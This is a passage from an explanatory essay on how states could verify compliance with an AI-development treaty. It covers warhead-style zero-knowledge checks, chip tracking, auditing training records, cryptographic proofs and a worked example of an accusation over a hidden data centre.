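The accused state may be able to prove its innocence without giving up its own secrets. The best-known model comes from nuclear disarmament. Inspectors need to know that a country is dismantling real warheads and not dummies, but a clear picture of the inside of a warhead would show them how to build one. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a way for a country to prove that a warhead is real without revealing its design.

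The inspectors pick a warhead they trust to be genuine, for instance one chosen at random from a deployed missile, and compare the others with it. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. The host country secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of the expected picture. If one detector should receive 300 counts and the agreed total is 1,000, the host loads it with 700. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector ends up at about 1,000, so the inspectors see an even result that contains no information about the design.

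The host could try to cheat by preparing a special bank of detectors that gives a blank result with a dummy warhead. So the inspectors choose at random which bank goes behind the trusted warhead and which behind the other object. Half the time, the special bank is behind the real warhead and the result is uneven. Each repetition halves the chance that the cheating goes undetected, and after ten rounds it is less than one in a thousand. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Glaser, Goldston and others tested the idea in a laboratory on metal blocks.

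This is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. AI verification can copy the inspectors' random choice and the host's hidden preparation, but it has no equivalent of the trusted warhead, because no standard object represents a country without an illicit training run. An accused state can prove things about the computers it admits to having, but it can't prove in this way that it has no others.

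*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty told missile types apart by measuring neutrons, and argues that nothing comparable can reveal whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious difficulty for a treaty that bans dangerous abilities, but less of a problem for one that limits chips, because inspectors can count them.

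### Accounting for the chips

An accused state could start with records of where its chips are and who uses them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established. It also discusses audits of how much computing power cloud companies supplied to each customer, which are new and more intrusive. Another new method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from trusted servers. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths can be at most about 200 kilometres away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that someone who extracts a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location.

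The state could also keep a record of all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. This would give checkers raw evidence of how the cluster had been used, but the paper does not cover undeclared computers.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model), suggests that the chips keep their own records. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage and save a hash of it on the chip. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in a harmless model just before each one. Inspectors would later pick some chips, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The owner would have to produce a training record that explains each hash.

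Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of the chips at a site took part in an illicit run and each holds a hash from it, a random sample of 22 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

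Chips already sold may lack the necessary security features, and Shavit accepts that some may be impossible to upgrade or even find. A state would also be unlikely to install the software his method needs on a hidden cluster. The method could clear a declared site. At a secret site, missing software would be evidence of a violation only if the treaty required that software.

### Repeating parts of the training

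The training record would contain the data in the order they were used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors could choose a few stretches, start each from its checkpoint, train on the stated data and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The result would not match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random errors.

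Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test that takes less computing and can cover the whole record. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. They found that this advantage is greatest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text, and then fades. If the record is accurate, the advantage for each portion of the data should peak at the checkpoint that the record lists right after it. They estimated that their new checks, run on 1 per cent of the data, would take 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original run.

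Researchers tried the tests on a small model they trained themselves, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and on public models with up to a billion. The tests exposed one training record that joined two different runs and another with invented checkpoints. The tests could not detect secret extra data, because an inspector can't test text that the record leaves out. Repeating the suspicious stretch of training did reveal the extra data, even when it was only 5 per cent and came from a different kind of source. A cheat who added a modest amount in a few stretches could still escape detection.

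They also had to stop a cheat from inventing a false training history to fit a finished model. They derived the model's starting numbers and the order of the data from a hash of the data. Changing one item would change both, so the false history would no longer fit. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. That gap is large because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

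The small size of the tests is another reason for caution. By the usual estimate, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations. A run of 10^27 would take roughly 150 million times as many.

Choi and colleagues' method requires the inspectors to see the data and the model. Shavit's solution is a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The state would give the inspectors only hashes at first. Later it would load the real files into the cluster, which would check them against the hashes, run the tests and report whether the record passed. This comes closest to the warhead test, since only the result leaves the cluster. But each side would have to be sure that nobody had hidden a back door in the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this might take years of collaboration.

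Even a perfect record covers only the work the state declares, so the state must also show that its chips had too little time left for an illicit run. Suppose a site could do 10^26 operations in 100 days, and inspectors confirm what 95 per cent of that capacity did. The remaining 5 per cent is enough for 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit in the MIRI draft. To rule out a violation, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent. A lower limit would require even more complete records.

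### How far zero-knowledge proofs reach

A mathematical zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted cluster. The state would publish a commitment to its data and model, and then a proof that training on the data produced the model. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the data or the model.

Nobody can produce such a proof for a large model today. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network of 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take about six months for that network, and GPT-2 is twelve times larger.

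Proofs take less computation when training changes only a small part of a model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step for a restricted kind of fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. A laptop could check the final proof in about a fifth of a second. But such a proof doesn't cover the much larger training run that created the model.

Liang and colleagues propose that a developer prove how a finished model scored on a test, rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test questions. They estimate that the proof would take about a minute or less for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. They added up times for separate operations on artificial data, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer. The proof would not show how many operations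 the training used, and a state could submit a weak model and hide a strong one.

### A worked example

Suppose a treaty like the MIRI draft is in force, and one member suspects that another has hidden chips equivalent to 29,000 H100s in an old textile mill. On the assumptions used earlier, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts and could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's limit, in 100 days. Infrared satellite images taken over six weeks show that the mill's vents stay equally hot day and night. An insider has supplied photographs of rows of servers, serial-number labels, and a screen showing part of a training log.

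The accuser first separates its claims. It has high confidence that the mill contains far more than 16 unmonitored AI chips, but only medium confidence that they are training a banned model, because the evidence for that is one photograph of a screen. The chips alone would be a violation, so the accuser can base its public case on them and state its lower confidence about the training.

| Evidence | What the public gets | What the inspectorate gets | What the accuser keeps |
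|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial images of the mill's new power line and cooling units | Everything, once inspectors have reached the mill or the state has refused them | Everything, at once | Nothing |
| Infrared images | A written summary and a commitment | Dated copies with less detail | The full-quality originals |
| Photographs of servers and labels | A commitment to each picture | A typed list of some serial numbers and a rough floor plan | The pictures and their dates |
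| Photograph of the training log | A commitment and the words "medium confidence" | The approximate start date and number of chips | The picture |
| The insider | Nothing | Nothing | Name, job and means of contact |

The accuser gives the inspectorate its material first, because early publicity can prompt the accused to clear out a site, as may have happened at Turquzabad. The accuser publishes the commitments on the day it hands over the file, so that it can't later change its evidence to match what the inspectors find.

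The serial numbers are probably the most useful items. Inspectors can ask the manufacturer who bought the chips and trace later sales, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the photographs. But releasing the numbers could expose the source if, for example, only six technicians ever enter the hall. The risk is lower if 200 people helped to unload the servers. The accused state may also have given different employees slightly different details to see which version leaks. The accuser should therefore pass on only what many employees could have known.

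A state may not have much evidence it can release without exposing its sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But it also notes that a violator could confine the secret to a small group of closely watched people, and an informant in such a group would be much easier to find.

The accused state could answer that the mill is a cold store. If that is true, it can settle the matter by letting inspectors in, who would find no servers and a building that does not match the floor plan. The inspectorate should then publish that result, and the accuser should have to open its commitments to the satellite images, so that making a false accusation has consequences.

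The accused state could say that the computers mine cryptocurrency, which inspectors could check quickly because they can verify mining output without repeating the work. Or it could admit to having the chips but deny the banned training run. It would still have broken the rule on unmonitored chips, but it could answer the more serious charge by producing its records and letting inspectors rerun some of the recorded computations in a trusted cluster. Finally, it could say that the building contains military computers and refuse to let anyone in.

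### If the state refuses

Shavit thinks a refusal to cooperate would itself be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Syria refused access because it was hiding a reactor, but an innocent state might also refuse in order to protect secrets at an ordinary military site.

How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on what the inspectors asked for. If guilty states refuse nine times out of ten and innocent ones three times out of ten, someone who thought guilt 25 per cent likely should think it 50 per cent likely after a refusal. If the inspectors ask for something less intrusive, so that innocent states refuse only one time in twenty but guilty states refuse as often as before, a refusal raises the estimate from 25 to about 86 per cent.

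Inspectors should therefore offer easy ways to comply. They could ask to count the chips without seeing any files or screens, or to read the electricity meter. Shavit suggests that the inspected state could remove the storage drives and send sampled servers to a neutral site, so that no inspector enters the building. A state that refuses all of these offers has few innocent explanations for doing so, though it can still keep inspectors out, as Assad did for years.

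### Forged pictures

Image generators can now produce a convincing picture of a server hall in seconds, and a cryptographic commitment doesn't help, because a forger can commit to a fake. Some cameras add a cryptographic signature to each picture, but an insider is unlikely to have used one, and the signature might identify the camera. Inspectors get around this by checking a photograph's details against the site. A forger who had never been inside the building would have to guess details such as the chips' serial numbers and the position of the doors. If inspectors find the chips, it no longer matters much whether the photograph was genuine.

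Forgery also helps a guilty government, which can dismiss a real picture as a fake. In 2008 sceptics had to point to a patch of one image that looked too sharp, but now a government can just say that AI made the picture. Publishing an insider's photographs is therefore less useful than it was, and an accuser loses less by keeping them secret.

A training log is even easier to forge, so stolen checkpoints and data would be better evidence. Choi and colleagues designed their tests for a developer that wants to prove how it trained its own model, but inspectors could also run them on stolen checkpoints and data. A forger would probably have to do most of the training to pass them. But a rich accuser could train such a model itself and claim to have stolen it, and the tests would not show where the training happened.

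### States without satellites

Few governments have their own infrared satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that other countries could rely on the United States to watch China, and on China to watch the United States, because each wants to catch the other. That seems reasonable as long as the two are rivals. The arrangement would not protect a small state that both accused, and it would fail if they agreed to overlook each other's violations. The inspectorate could reduce this dependence by ordering its own images from several commercial companies.

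Smaller states could also help track the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for data centres, partly because a state could easily hide 5,000 chips, which draw only about 6 megawatts. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so an inspectorate could record each chip as it leaves the factory. This works much less well for chips sold before the records began.

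### If the run finishes first

Suppose the insider takes the photographs on day 30 of the run. The accuser needs three weeks to assess them, the inspectorate needs two weeks to study the file, and the state uses the full five days before it lets anyone in. Inspectors enter the mill on day 70. If the state delays them for another month, the run will be over before they get in.

They could still find the chips and prove the violation, but they could not undo it. Shavit points out that once a model exists, its owner can secretly copy the weights and run the model on consumer hardware. Switching off the state's declared clusters in the meantime would not stop a run in an undeclared one. A government that expected a dangerous model within weeks might bomb the mill instead. If the model was already finished, the bombing would destroy the chips and the best evidence but leave the model intact.

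The accuser would have much more time if it acted while the accused state was still building the site. But it would then have no training log, only evidence of chips arriving at an unmonitored building. That would justify an inspection only if the treaty made unmonitored chips a violation in themselves.
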